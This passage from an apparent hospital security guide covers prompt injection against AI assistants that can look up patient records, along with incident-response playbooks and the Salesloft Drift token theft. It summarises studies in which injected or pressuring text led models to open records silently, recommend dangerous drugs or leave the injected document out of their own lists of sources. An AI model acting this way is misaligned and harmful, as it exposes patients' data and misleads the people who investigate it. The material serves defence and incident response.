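Stricter instructions greatly reduced unnecessary use. For DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS, it fell from 13.8–96.9% of trials when instructions encouraged it to 1.3–6.7% under the formal policy. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 20.9% with encouragement to 0.51% with no added restriction, and to zero at the two stricter levels.

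Under the formal policy, 48% to 93% of the remaining unnecessary lookups by DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS left no marked identifier in the answer, which made them hard to see. This does not necessarily mean the models concealed anything, because a competent answer about kidney disease would not need to include a passport number. The unneeded identifiers also did not clearly improve the answers.

When the user's message claimed that all tool use was approved, the same three models used the identity tool in 43% to 76% of trials across the three levels in the table, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% for a plain request. All the silent access that remained under the formal policy came from messages that claimed approval or told the model to ignore the rules.

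Strict wording also suppressed some necessary lookups. Under the plain instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the identity lookups that its tasks required. In a hospital, an assistant could similarly fail to verify a patient's date of birth when a nurse asks it to.

The results don't transfer directly to the injected fax. Lee, Banerjee and Lee tested pressure in the user's own message, not in injected documents. A model might give a claim of approval less weight in a letter than in a user's message, or it might treat both the same. The experiment also did not measure how often a model opens another patient's chart, because the identity tool returned details of the patient the task was about. The ranking is provisional because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each had one run with one wording, while the other models had five wordings.

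### A check before each lookup

Lee, Banerjee and Lee then tried stopping unnecessary lookups before the software carried them out. They took 5,188 identity lookups that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the formal policy, of which 1,356 were unnecessary and 3,832 were needed. They ran three different checks on the same set, none of which received the patient's identifiers.

| Who or what checked the lookup | Unnecessary lookups allowed | Needed lookups blocked |
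|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, judging its own proposals | 0.885% (12) | 1.253% (48) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.574% (22) |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

Without a check, silent access occurred in 3.72% of the trials that needed no identifiers. DeepSeek's self-check cut this to about 0.02%, and the other two checks eliminated it.

These are best-case figures, because the researchers gave the checking models the same test of necessity they had used to label the tasks, and the fixed rule used the labels themselves. A hospital would have to write its own test, and real requests are harder to classify. For example, it isn't clear whether "Summarise this letter and add anything relevant" needs identifiers.

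The fixed rule looks the most promising against injection, although nobody tested it on injected documents here. The checking models read the user's request and the first model's reasoning, either of which could repeat wording from a malicious letter. The fixed rule depends only on the task type, so the letter's wording can't affect it. However, the hospital has to know the task type in advance, which is realistic for a fax summariser but much less so for an open-ended chat tool.

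### What medical injection experiments have measured

Most experiments on prompt injection in medicine ask whether an attacker can change the model's answer. They don't count which records the model opened.

The best-known study is *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025). It staged conversations between a simulated patient and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers ran each of 12 clinical scenarios three times per model, with and without an injection. Some injections adapted to the patient's situation, while others supplied fabricated studies or guidelines in support of a dangerous drug.

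The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 injected conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an injection. Two exchanges later, the recommendation persisted in 69.4% of the injected conversations. In a smaller test of larger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five injection attempts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five.

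Software inserted the malicious text into the patient's own message before the message reached the model. This resembles an attack through a compromised browser more than one through a faxed letter. The models had no patient records to open, so the 94.4% doesn't measure how often injected text would make a model open one.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, ran a test closer to the fax example by adding one passage to the end of a patient's record. They tested whether several AI agents discussing a case would catch a falsehood that a single model accepts. Using questions from US medical licensing exams, they counted how often a correct answer changed to the wrong option chosen by the attacker.

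| System | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 52.2% | 28.7% |
| MDAgents (one agent or a team, depending on the case) | 60.9% | 26.8% |
| MedAgents (specialists who discuss until they agree) | Not tested | 21.7% |

Discussion among the agents gave little protection because they had all read the same injected passage. When an MDAgents team ran on Llama, most of its members agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two thirds with one. So a second AI reviewer that reads the same fax should not count as an independent check.

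The earlier imaging experiment by Clusmann and colleagues also tested whether injections altered findings. GPT-4o missed 22% of cancerous lesions without an injection and 89% with one. The models tested are now old, but the experiment shows that the instruction doesn't have to be in a text document.

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) is a partial exception to the focus on answers, because it recorded whether injected text disclosed patient records or triggered unwanted tool calls. Kearns attacked an application that writes medical reports, in tests with synthetic patients and five small models. The original design gave one agent every tool. Seven of 70 attempts to extract data or hidden instructions through chart fields or reference material disclosed patient records. This is evidence that injected text can expose records in a clinical application, although the count would miss a lookup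 that left no trace in the output.

### Which defences reduce the risk?

Filters that search for suspicious text catch only crude attacks. Kearns's filter rejected two of 20 malicious texts placed in chart fields, both of them generic commands to override instructions, and missed instructions written as clinical notes.

Sakib and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared seven existing defences. Warning the model about injected text barely helped the Llama systems. The best of the seven, PromptArmor, finds and removes suspicious passages, but attacks still succeeded 10% to 24% of the time. For MDAgents, the best existing defence against each attack stopped passages that gave the model a direct command, but a note claiming that a team of specialists had reached a consensus still worked in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

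Their own defence separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations, rather than looking for malicious text. If a judgement may have influenced the answer, a model checks every judgement in the record against the findings alone. The software then removes any unsupported judgement, and the system answers again. Attack success rates on the exam questions fell to between 4% and 7%, while accuracy on clean cases dropped by less than a point. An attacker who could rewrite the passage up to five times after seeing the answers still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases.

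This check protects the content of an answer but would do little to prevent an unwanted lookup. It runs after the system has reached its first decision, and a tool-using assistant could already have opened the chart by then. It also treats the findings as true, so a forged laboratory value would pass.

Restricting permissions has the best evidence for preventing access to patient records. Kearns rebuilt the report application so that each agent had only the data and tools it needed for its part of the job, and software blocked every tool call outside a written list. Disclosures of patient records fell from seven to none. Successful attempts to trigger unwanted tool calls fell from seven in 25 to none, although in six of those seven cases the model was still misled into attempting the call and the software blocked it.

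These numbers warrant some caution because the original application had an unusual weakness, a conversation shared between users' requests, and the redesign changed several things at once. Kearns also ran each attack once per model and was the only person who scored the results. The new design added roughly 5 to 72 seconds to the median report time, but it produced accurate reports more often.

Controls on an assistant's answers can make an investigation harder if they are the only defence. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal activity so that it withholds information the user has no permission to see. In tests on medical-system data, the method cut leakage in the output to between 0% and 2.5%. But it works on data that is already in the prompt. If an assistant opened the wrong chart and then withheld the contents, its answer would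 not reveal that the chart had been opened.

For the example hospital, the most useful change would be to stop the model from supplying the patient number. Staff would confirm which patient the fax concerns, and the vendor's software would insert that patient's number into every lookup. Goh and colleagues recommend a more general authorisation gate, which checks whether the model is allowed to make each tool call before the call reaches another system. Ideally, the EHR would also restrict lookups to the confirmed patient, so that a mistake in the vendor's software could not reopen access to every patient's records.

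An attacker could still put a particular person's name on the letter, and staff would then confirm that person's chart in good faith. The lock would limit the damage to one patient, and restricting the assistant to plain-text summaries and blocking outgoing messages would make it difficult to get the data out.

The summary could still be false. In Kearns's redesigned application, text in chart fields altered the reported Covid-19 diagnosis in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 23 of 30 before the redesign. Kearns suggests having ordinary software copy clinical values into the finished report so that the model cannot change them, but has not tested this. The nurse at the example hospital would then see the kidney results exactly as the EHR returned them, but would still need to check the summary against the fax.

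## What should responders do when injected text has opened patient records?

At the example hospital, the response begins when someone notices that the assistant's account has opened charts nobody asked for. The playbook below lists the steps in order. A small hospital can assign several steps to one person.

| Step | Owner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block the assistant's record lookups | On-call security lead | No more charts open, and the block deletes no evidence |
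| 2. Decide whether fax summaries can continue | Incident commander and clinical safety lead | The injected text may have changed the summaries too |
| 3. Hold queued actions | Vendor's on-call engineer | Waiting lookups or messages could run later |
| 4. Save the logs and version details | Vendor liaison | Stored prompts expire, and repairs overwrite settings |
| 5. Find every copy of the text and every session that read it | Security analyst | A missed copy can restart the incident |
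| 6. Match sessions to the EHR access log | EHR audit analyst | The log includes charts that the summaries never mention |
| 7. Sort affected patients by what happened to their data | Privacy officer | An opened chart and a leaked one need different follow-up |
| 8. Remove the text and narrow the assistant's permissions | Vendor and the hospital's EHR team | A reworded letter would otherwise work again |
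| 9. Test, then restore access in stages | AI technical lead; the incident commander and clinical safety lead approve | One clean test run proves little |

Responders can work on several steps at once, but they have to finish step 4 before starting step 8, because cleaning up the system destroys part of the evidence.

### Which signals should start the response?

The most useful signal is a lookup of a chart that belongs to someone other than the patient the request concerns. The Health Sector Coordinating Council gives a documentation agent that queries unrelated patient records as an example of tool misuse. Alerting on every such lookup would be too strict at the example hospital, because the assistant first reads a new fax before anyone has matched it to a chart. A letter about a J. Rivera might reasonably lead the assistant to open three charts with similar names. A workable rule would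 raise an alert when the name and date of birth on an opened chart both differ from those on the fax, or when one request opens a fourth chart.

Volume is a weaker signal. *Input threats*, guidance from the software security nonprofit OWASP, lists high frequency as a suspicious pattern of use. Counting chart openings would catch a letter that triggers 25 of them, but an attacker who asks for one extra chart per letter would stay within the normal range. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) also suggest watching for a burst of refusals followed by a completed request, which can mean that someone kept rewording an attack until it worked.

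Staff reports are the least dependable of these signals. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the EHR of a European university hospital, where 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months. Users volunteered less feedback than the 28 physicians in the one-month pilot had, and Yuksel concluded that hospitals also need automated monitoring. Staff also can't report record access they never see. They are more likely to notice a summary that mentions a stranger or makes an odd recommendation, and the Council wants them to have an easy way to report it, separate from ordinary IT tickets.

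The on-call lead shouldn't wait for proof of an attack before blocking lookups. The alert may turn out to be a mistyped patient number, but an hour-long block causes little disruption and is easy to reverse.

### Which part should the hospital switch off?

| Switch off | What stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Record lookups | The assistant opens no more charts | The letter could still distort summaries |
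| The fax and portal feed | New copies stop reaching the model | Lookups can return copies already filed in charts |
| The whole assistant | Both of the above | Staff have to process every letter by hand |

Responders should disable record lookups first. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend being able to revoke an agent's access to a single connection within minutes, without redeploying the application. The example hospital can do this by suspending the assistant's EHR account, even if it can't reach the vendor.

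The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises containing prompt injection by blocking the malicious document so that the system can't retrieve it again. For misuse of an agent's tools, it advises disabling the tools or making them read-only. When a fax containing injected text makes an agent open patient charts, responders need to block the fax and disable the tools, because an agent with read-only tools could still open charts.

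The incident commander and the clinical safety lead then decide whether the summaries should continue. They can ask a clinician to compare a few recent summaries with the original faxes. If the clinician finds anything that the fax doesn't support, or if nobody can do this within the hour, the summaries should stop too and staff should switch to the fallback procedure.

Blocking the account may leave jobs waiting that could run as soon as access returns, such as retries of failed lookups or a batch of faxes that the vendor's software saved for the morning. The Council wants hospitals to test at least once a year that they can hold such actions. At the example hospital, the vendor's engineer pauses the queue and the privacy officer reviews what is in it, starting with outgoing faxes and portal replies because releasing them could send patient data outside the hospital.

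### What evidence should they save?

CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment, while the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises stopping the harm first. Suspending an account deletes nothing, so in this incident the hospital can suspend the account first and make the copies immediately afterwards. Clearing the assistant's memory or editing its standing instructions destroys evidence, so those steps have to wait until the copies are made.

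The vendor's retention period sets the deadline. Suppose the malicious letter arrived on Monday morning, an analyst noticed the strange lookups on Saturday night, and the logging company deletes records after seven days. The earliest evidence would disappear on Monday. The vendor liaison should therefore ask on Saturday night for a hold on deletion, and confirm in writing that the export will contain the full prompts and outputs, the model version and the settings, as well as:

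- every retrieved document, with an identifier that leads back to the original;
- every tool call, with its time, patient number and result;
- a record of where the software displayed or sent each output;
- the vendor's record of outgoing network requests.

The hospital saves its own EHR access log, the original fax image and the fax machine's record of the sending number. Someone should also note how much the vendor's clock differs from the hospital's.

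For systems whose full prompts are too sensitive to keep, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing either redacted text or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) with the time, user and model. A hash would be nearly useless here because it covers the whole prompt, so nobody could search it for a letter included in the prompt. Redacted text would work much better, as long as the redaction leaves the patient numbers in the tool calls.

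The identifiers matter because, without them, investigators may have to guess which records an agent used. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied saved runs of AI agents in a simulated bank. Before each action, the agent had listed the inputs it was relying on by short labels such as "in-3". The researchers asked two language models to work out from the logs which records the agent had cited. In 28 cases, the answer depended on a table linking labels to records, which the researchers had withheld. One of the models, Sonnet, still named a source in 26 of these cases. It was right in 22, but those answers were guesses because the evidence it received didn't support them. Both models did better at giving supported answers when they had the table, and a simple program with fixed rules resolved the same questions correctly.

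A hospital should therefore do its matching with a script or a database query, and should ask the vendor for any table that links document labels to documents. An AI tool can help with reading, but an investigator has to check its findings against the logs. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a model's safety rules can block the analysis of malicious text, so they recommend arranging access beforehand to an alternative model in an isolated environment.

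Investigators also can't rely on the agent's account of its sources. In a small set of related test runs by Yun and colleagues, attacks using injected text succeeded four times. Each time, the agent's list of sources for the first harmful action omitted the document containing the injected text.

### How do they find every session that read the letter?

The numbers in the rest of this example are invented. From Monday to Saturday, the hospital's staff started 1,900 sessions with the assistant. A session is one request and the lookups that follow it. About half were fax summaries. The malicious letter contains a sentence that looks like a clerical request to check neighbouring patient numbers for duplicate records.

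The security analyst begins with the exact sentence and searches the saved prompts. An exact search is likely to miss some copies, because text recognition can turn the same faxed word into different spellings. The analyst also searches by document identifier, by sending number and for parts of the sentence. The search has to cover the places from which the assistant could read the letter again:

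- the fax queue and the patient's chart;
- the search index, which may hold the letter in several pieces;
- any memory that the assistant keeps between sessions;
- notes into which staff pasted a summary;
- other AI tools that receive the same documents.

Each new copy may lead to more sessions, so the analyst repeats the search until nothing new turns up. A session counts if the letter's text was in the prompt, even if the nurse never opened the fax. In the example, the letter entered 14 sessions, five through the fax queue and nine later through a chart lookup. If the hospital had blocked only the fax feed on Monday afternoon, those nine sessions could still have happened.

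Responders can set a rough upper limit on the number of charts opened once they know that 14 sessions were involved. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend asking what an attacker could have reached from a compromised session, as well as what the attacker did. The assistant's account could search every patient, but the vendor's software stops each request at 25 charts, so the 14 sessions could have opened at most 14 × 25 = 350 charts. The incident commander can use that figure on Saturday night, before anyone has finished the matching.

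### How do they match sessions to the EHR access log?

The EHR audit analyst exports every line under the assistant's account for the six days and joins them to the inference log, ideally on a session identifier that appears in both. The table shows three lines from such a join, which are also invented.

| Time | Record opened | Session | Patient in that request | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Patient A | 0417 | Patient A | Expected |
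| 10:02:14 | Patient B | 0417 | Patient A | Out of context |
| 10:06:40 | Patient C | None | Unknown | Missing log entry or stolen credential |

Without a shared identifier, the analyst has to match by time, which leaves many lines ambiguous. For example, 1,900 sessions over six days is about 317 a day. If these are spread across ten working hours and each lasts 40 seconds, an average of 0.35 other sessions will be running at any moment. If requests arrive at random, the chance that at least one other session overlaps with a given lookup is 1 − e^(−0.35), or about 30%.

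Matching on the patient number as well resolves most of these cases. The inference log records the number the model supplied in its tool call, and the access log records which chart the EHR opened. If both show Patient B within two or three seconds of each other, the match is probably right. The analyst should label any lines that remain unclear as unresolved. In 277 of the 694 saved runs from Yun and colleagues, fixed rules could not settle whether an incident had occurred. For privacy purposes, the hospital should count an unresolved lookup as an opened record until someone explains it.

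The join has to cover all 1,900 sessions, including the 1,886 that never read the letter, so the hospital can find a second malicious letter with different wording or a thief using the assistant's EHR credential. It also gives a baseline for ordinary mistakes. In the example, 11 of the 14 sessions that read the letter opened charts out of context (79%), compared with 5 of the other 1,886 (0.3%). The analyst investigates those five separately.

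This comparison helps fill a gap in most logs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what AI agents do, explains that a flat log can show that an agent retrieved a document and later called a tool, but not whether the document influenced the call. The large difference between the two groups makes the letter the likely cause. The case is stronger if the tool calls requested neighbouring patient numbers, as instructed in the letter. The privacy officer doesn't need this proof to start counting, because the charts were opened either way.

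### What if the log names a clinician?

Some assistants, such as Stanford's ChatEHR, use the login of the person asking. The EHR access log may then show a nurse opening 20 strangers' charts, which looks like snooping.

The analyst should compare each line of the access log with the inference log before anyone questions the nurse's conduct. A tool call for the same patient within a few seconds points to the assistant. So does the pace, because a person rarely opens 20 charts in 40 seconds. The device, network address or application name in the log may establish whether the nurse or the assistant opened a chart. Lines without a matching tool call need a separate explanation, such as the nurse's own work, a stolen login or a missing log entry. The analyst can't judge the account as a whole, because the nurse may have opened some of the charts and the assistant the rest.

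To contain the incident, the hospital should revoke the assistant's permission to act for users rather than suspend the nurse's login. Suspending the login would shut the nurse out of patients' charts while leaving the assistant running for everyone else. Any disciplinary process should wait until the matching is complete.

Better logs would remove most of the doubt. Lee and colleagues, who studied silent access, recommend that EHR access logs record an agent's tool calls along with the task and purpose of use.

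### How many patients did it affect?

At the end of the matching, the example hospital has these figures:

| What the hospital counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Sessions over six days | 1,900 |
| Sessions that read the letter | 14 |
| Of those, sessions that opened charts out of context | 11 |
| Patients whose records those sessions opened out of context | 212 |
| Of those, patients whose data appeared in an output | 31 |
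| Patients whose data is known to have left through the attack | 0 |

An investigator who had only the requests and answers would have found 31 patients and missed the other 181 (85% of the total), whose charts the assistant opened but wrote nothing about. As the silent-access study found with identifiers, investigators can't tell from an ordinary-looking answer what a model looked up. An inference log that includes tool calls supplies much of the missing information, but the EHR access log is still the better check because the vendor's software doesn't write it.

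Neither log is complete. The EHR may record a patient search as one line or not at all, no matter how many names the search returns. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging how much data each tool call returned, which would make a search that returned many names stand out. Responders would then add the patients named in the stored result to the total. In this example, the letter triggered no searches.

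The privacy officer should read all 14 outputs in full. A program that searches for names would miss a phrase such as "the other patient's dialysis". For the same reason, Lee and colleagues treat their text-matching counts of leaked identifiers as a minimum. The officer also needs to find out who saw each summary and whether anyone copied it into a chart, because clinicians would have to correct any affected chart.

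The zero in the last row depends on three checks. The vendor's network records show no requests to unfamiliar addresses during the 14 sessions, the assistant had no tool that could send messages, and staff confirm that they didn't forward the summaries. If the vendor could not supply its network records, the correct entry would be "unknown", and the hospital would have to account for that uncertainty when deciding whom to notify.

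All 212 patients' data also passed through the model provider and is now stored in the logging company's records, under the existing contracts. The vendor's export for the investigation creates another copy. The hospital should limit who can open it and set a date for deleting it.

### How do they remove the cause?

The EHR team first puts a sealed copy of the letter in the evidence file. It then blocks the assistant from retrieving the original, and the vendor deletes the letter's text from the search index and stored memory. The block comes before the deletion because many indexes rebuild overnight from the source documents. If the original is still available in the chart, the next rebuild will restore its text.

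Responders should check stored memory separately, because a summary of an earlier conversation could preserve the instruction in different words. The Council recommends that agents keep no memory between sessions where possible, or delete it when a session ends. The example hospital doesn't need memory to summarise faxes, so the vendor can turn it off permanently.

A rule that blocks the letter's exact sentence is worth adding for a few days, because the sender may try the same text again. But it won't stop reworded attacks, and Meghnagi and colleagues point out that an attacker can phrase an attack in an essentially unlimited number of ways. The request to check neighbouring patient numbers could become a question about siblings, a billing query or a note in Spanish. A broader rule would catch more of these but would also block genuine letters, since doctors write to ask for someone's records.

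The lasting fix is for both the vendor's software and the EHR to restrict every lookup to the patient staff have confirmed. Sometimes a task needs a second chart, such as when a newborn's letter refers to the mother's results. The Council lists access to records beyond the immediate clinical context among the actions that need human approval, so a nurse would approve that lookup on screen.

### How many test runs are enough?

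The team tests on an isolated copy of the system with synthetic patients and traceable identifiers, as in the silent-access study. It first runs the original letter against the old configuration to confirm that the test can reproduce the attack. Yun and colleagues lacked a working baseline when they tested whether removing a document would prevent a harmful action. They ran the one suitable case twice with the document and twice without it. The action never occurred in either condition, so they could not tell whether removal had any effect.

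They also tried three attack texts, each in 18 runs. One never succeeded, one succeeded once and one succeeded three times. All four successes came from the same model on the same bill-paying task. A tester who had chosen a different task, or stopped after five runs, could easily have reported that the system was safe. The hospital should therefore test the letter in each kind of request that can reach it, including a plain summary and a later question about the chart.

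Responders still need to repeat runs even if they keep the model's settings constant. Yun and colleagues used the least random setting and a fixed seed where the provider allowed it, but still warned that a hosted model might not give the same output twice.

Responders can also use the earlier arithmetic on resubmitting a fax to work out how high the attack's success rate could still plausibly be after n clean runs. The upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the success rate at which n clean runs would happen only 5% of the time.

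| Clean runs in a row | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

These figures apply to one version of the letter in one kind of request. Testing ten rewordings 300 times each would take 3,000 runs, which software can do unsupervised.

The testers should count how often the model outputs a tool call for the wrong patient and how often a wrong chart opens. The first count shows how easily the injected text still misleads the model. With the new restriction in place, the second should be zero whatever the first is. If even one wrong chart opens, the restriction has a flaw and the assistant stays offline. Because ordinary software enforces the restriction, testers will learn more from awkward cases than from repeating the same test thousands of times. They should try a fax about two patients, a chart that staff have recently merged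 with another, and a request with no confirmed patient.

The assistant also has to do its normal work after a repair. Meghnagi and colleagues advise rerunning a standing set of attacks and ordinary tasks after every repair, because changing a model's instructions can alter behaviour that seems unrelated. For the example hospital, the ordinary tasks might be to summarise 50 routine faxes correctly and give the right laboratory results.

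If the tests pass, the incident commander and the clinical safety lead can restore lookups for one clinic. For the first two weeks, the EHR audit analyst checks the join daily instead of weekly, and one unexplained chart is enough to suspend the account again. CoSAI recommends holding the review meeting within one to two weeks of resolving an incident, so the hospital can present the results of this trial period there.

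### How does CoSAI's playbook compare?

CoSAI's sample workflow for prompt injection solves a narrower problem than this playbook. The workflow's main advantage is speed, because software can run it on every incoming document.

The workflow ends if its opening scan finds no known attack pattern. The letter in the example reads like a clerical request, so the scan would probably miss it. The workflow also has no step for receiving an alert from the EHR access log, which is the hospital's best signal.

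Even if the scan caught the letter, the workflow's document branch wouldn't block the record tool or hold queued actions, so an assistant that had already read the letter could keep opening charts. The workflow also has no record check, no clinical review and no step for testing the system before the incident closes.

The rest of CoSAI's framework covers some of what the workflow omits. It recommends estimating which users and data an incident affected, and trying to reproduce the attack after a repair. A responder who opens only the sample playbook won't see these recommendations. The example hospital could still run the workflow as an automatic alarm on incoming faxes. An alert would send responders to step 1 of the hospital's own playbook, as would a second alarm from the EHR access log.

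## What should a hospital do when a vendor's API key is stolen?

When the assistant vendor phones the example hospital to report a stolen API key, the on-call security lead first has to ask which key it was, because three keys connect the hospital, the vendor and the model provider.

| Key | What a thief can do | Who can revoke it | Whose logs show its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's credential for the hospital's EHR | Read any chart the account can search, and change entries if the account can write | The hospital | The hospital's (EHR access log) |
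| The vendor's key to the model provider | Send prompts at the vendor's expense, and possibly fetch stored files | The vendor or the model provider | The model provider's |
| The hospital's own key to the vendor | Send requests in the hospital's name and read the answers | The vendor, or the hospital if it has a control panel | The vendor's, plus the EHR access log for any lookups that follow |

The EHR credential is the most dangerous for patients, because a thief who can reach the hospital's interface can use it to open charts without going through the model. If the account can also write to the record, staff have to check for altered or deleted entries, such as a missing allergy.

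A thief who has only the vendor's key to the model provider can't open charts, because the vendor's software carries out the tool calls. But the thief can run other work at the vendor's expense, which can disrupt the hospital. If the provider allows the vendor 1,000 requests a minute and the thief sends 950, all of the vendor's customers share the remaining 50, and fax summaries stall. Some model providers also store files and past outputs that the same key can retrieve, so the hospital should ask what the stolen key could retrieve. If it could retrieve stored prompts, patient data may have leaked too.

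The hospital has no contract with the model provider, so it depends on the vendor to get this key revoked and obtain the usage records. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns that hospitals often can't see all the subcontractors behind an AI product, which makes a joint response harder.

A thief could use the hospital's own key to the vendor to get patient data, even though the key doesn't give direct access to the EHR. For example, the thief could submit an invented fax and ask for a named patient's kidney results. The vendor's software would treat the request as the hospital's, look up the results with its own EHR credential and return them to the thief. The lookup would appear in the EHR access log as coming from the vendor's usual address and look like any other.

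A vendor may also keep several keys in one place, so an intruder who finds one may find the rest. Unless the vendor can show that it stored the EHR credential separately, the hospital should assume the thief has it too.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, thieves used credentials stolen from Salesloft, a sales software company, to copy data from its customers. Salesloft's product Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites. The theft affected more than 700 organisations, according to FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. Healthcare providers were among them, according to *The Salesloft Drift OAuth Supply-Chain Attack* (Harika, 2025).

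Drift used OAuth to connect to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. OAuth is a standard way for one program to use another without a person's password. The connecting program receives an access token, which works like a temporary pass, and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* security page includes the findings of Mandiant, which investigated the breach. Between March and June 2025, intruders got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and searched for secrets. They then reached Drift's environment in Amazon's cloud and took customers' OAuth tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account or why the tokens were in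 the cloud environment.

In Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the Salesforce exports to 8–18 August. The thieves searched the copied data for passwords and cloud keys, so the researchers judge that the main aim was to get more credentials. The thieves also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

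The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline of what happened to its own Salesforce account.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | A thief logs in with the stolen Drift credential |
| 13–16 August | The thief explores the system, copies some case data, counts records and checks the usage limits |
| 17 August | The thief copies the text of support cases in 3 minutes 22 seconds, then deletes the export job |
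| 20 August | Salesloft revokes the Drift connections to Salesforce, but Cloudflare doesn't yet know it is a victim |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare starts its full response, which includes disabling the Drift account and revoking its client ID and secrets |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its own customers |

Cloudflare received the notice six days after the export. Revoking the credential that day could prevent a second theft, but most of the remaining work was finding out what the thief had copied.

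Salesloft and Salesforce cut off the thieves' access to Salesforce on 20 August by revoking all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for it, but this didn't cover Drift's connections to other services. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Google revoked the email tokens. Salesloft replaced the client keys that it managed centrally, which voided the OAuth tokens issued under them, and took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with ordinary API keys had to revoke those keys themselves, inside each service.

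### The playbook for a stolen key

The example hospital's playbook gives each step an owner and a test of whether the step is complete.

| Step | Owner | Complete when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the report | Vendor liaison | A known contact has identified the key and the earliest possible date of theft |
| 2. Revoke or narrow the credential | On-call security lead for the EHR account; the vendor for its model key | The old credential fails a test |
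| 3. End live sessions and refresh tokens | EHR team and vendor | Old tokens fail a test |
| 4. Issue a replacement | EHR team, with the incident commander's approval | The vendor has closed the leak, and the new credential works |
| 5. Search for the thief's activity | EHR audit analyst | Every read has an explanation or a label of "unresolved" |
| 6. Look for further credentials | Security analyst | The owners have replaced every key the thief could have read |

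The hospital should start the searches in steps 5 and 6 while it waits for the vendor to close the leak. CoSAI's framework lists revoking leaked keys as part of the immediate response, and rotating keys and tokens as part of removing the cause.

### Confirming the report

A caller who reports a leak and asks the hospital to reconnect through a link may be the thief. The vendor liaison should hang up and call the vendor on the number in the hospital's own records. Health-ISAC's *Shiny Hunters Impact to Health Sector and Recommended Mitigation Strategies*, an alert from the health sector's threat-sharing organisation, recommends the same kind of callback for password reset requests.

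Replying to the vendor's email is also risky, because an intruder at the vendor may be reading its mail. Health-ISAC ran seven exercises with its members, and separate communication channels were among the priorities that emerged, according to Industrial Cyber's *Health-ISAC flags gaps in cyber resilience and incident response*.

The liaison needs answers to four questions:

- Which key is it? The vendor should give its name or identifier, never the key itself.
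- When could the thief first have had it, and how does the vendor know?
- Does the intruder still have access to the vendor's systems?
- From which network addresses does the vendor's own software connect?

If nobody at the vendor answers within 15 minutes, the security lead should suspend the assistant's EHR account without waiting for confirmation, because the suspension is easy to do and to reverse.

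The vendor's first answers may also be wrong. On 20 August, Salesloft told customers that the problem affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also taken email tokens. PagerDuty's *Salesloft Drift Data Breach* (2025) records three separate messages from Salesloft, on 20, 23 and 27 August, each with new information or instructions. A hospital that closed its investigation after the first message would have missed the later ones.

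Some victims are not notified. The software company Elastic used Drift but had no notice that the theft affected it. It investigated anyway and found that the thieves could have reached one email account. The example hospital should also check its logs when it learns from the news that its vendor was breached.

### Why a new key may not shut the thief out

Revoking a simple API key normally ends access at once because the receiving service checks the key on every request. With OAuth, the vendor's software uses its key to obtain tokens and sends those tokens with its requests, so a token the thief already has may keep working after the vendor changes the key.

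Suppose the thief obtains a one-hour access token at 8:50, and the vendor replaces its key at 9:00. The thief can still read charts until 9:50. If the thief also has a refresh token, and the EHR's login service accepts it without checking the new key, the thief can exchange it at 9:50 for another hour of access. The thief can keep renewing access this way until the refresh token expires, which may take weeks.

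Whether replacing a key also cancels its tokens depends on the service. Salesloft's tokens stopped working when it replaced its central client keys, but responders shouldn't assume that their EHR works the same way. They should revoke the refresh tokens, end every live session and then try to open a test patient's chart with an old token. If the chart opens, the thief may still have access.

In a 2026 alert about ShinyHunters, an extortion group that steals data from cloud services, Health-ISAC recommends having containment steps ready before an attack. These steps, which also apply to Drift, include ending user sessions, revoking refresh tokens, resetting credentials and disabling suspicious OAuth applications. Health-ISAC also recommends alerts for new OAuth applications, unusual bulk downloads and unusual API calls.

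### When can the hospital issue a replacement?

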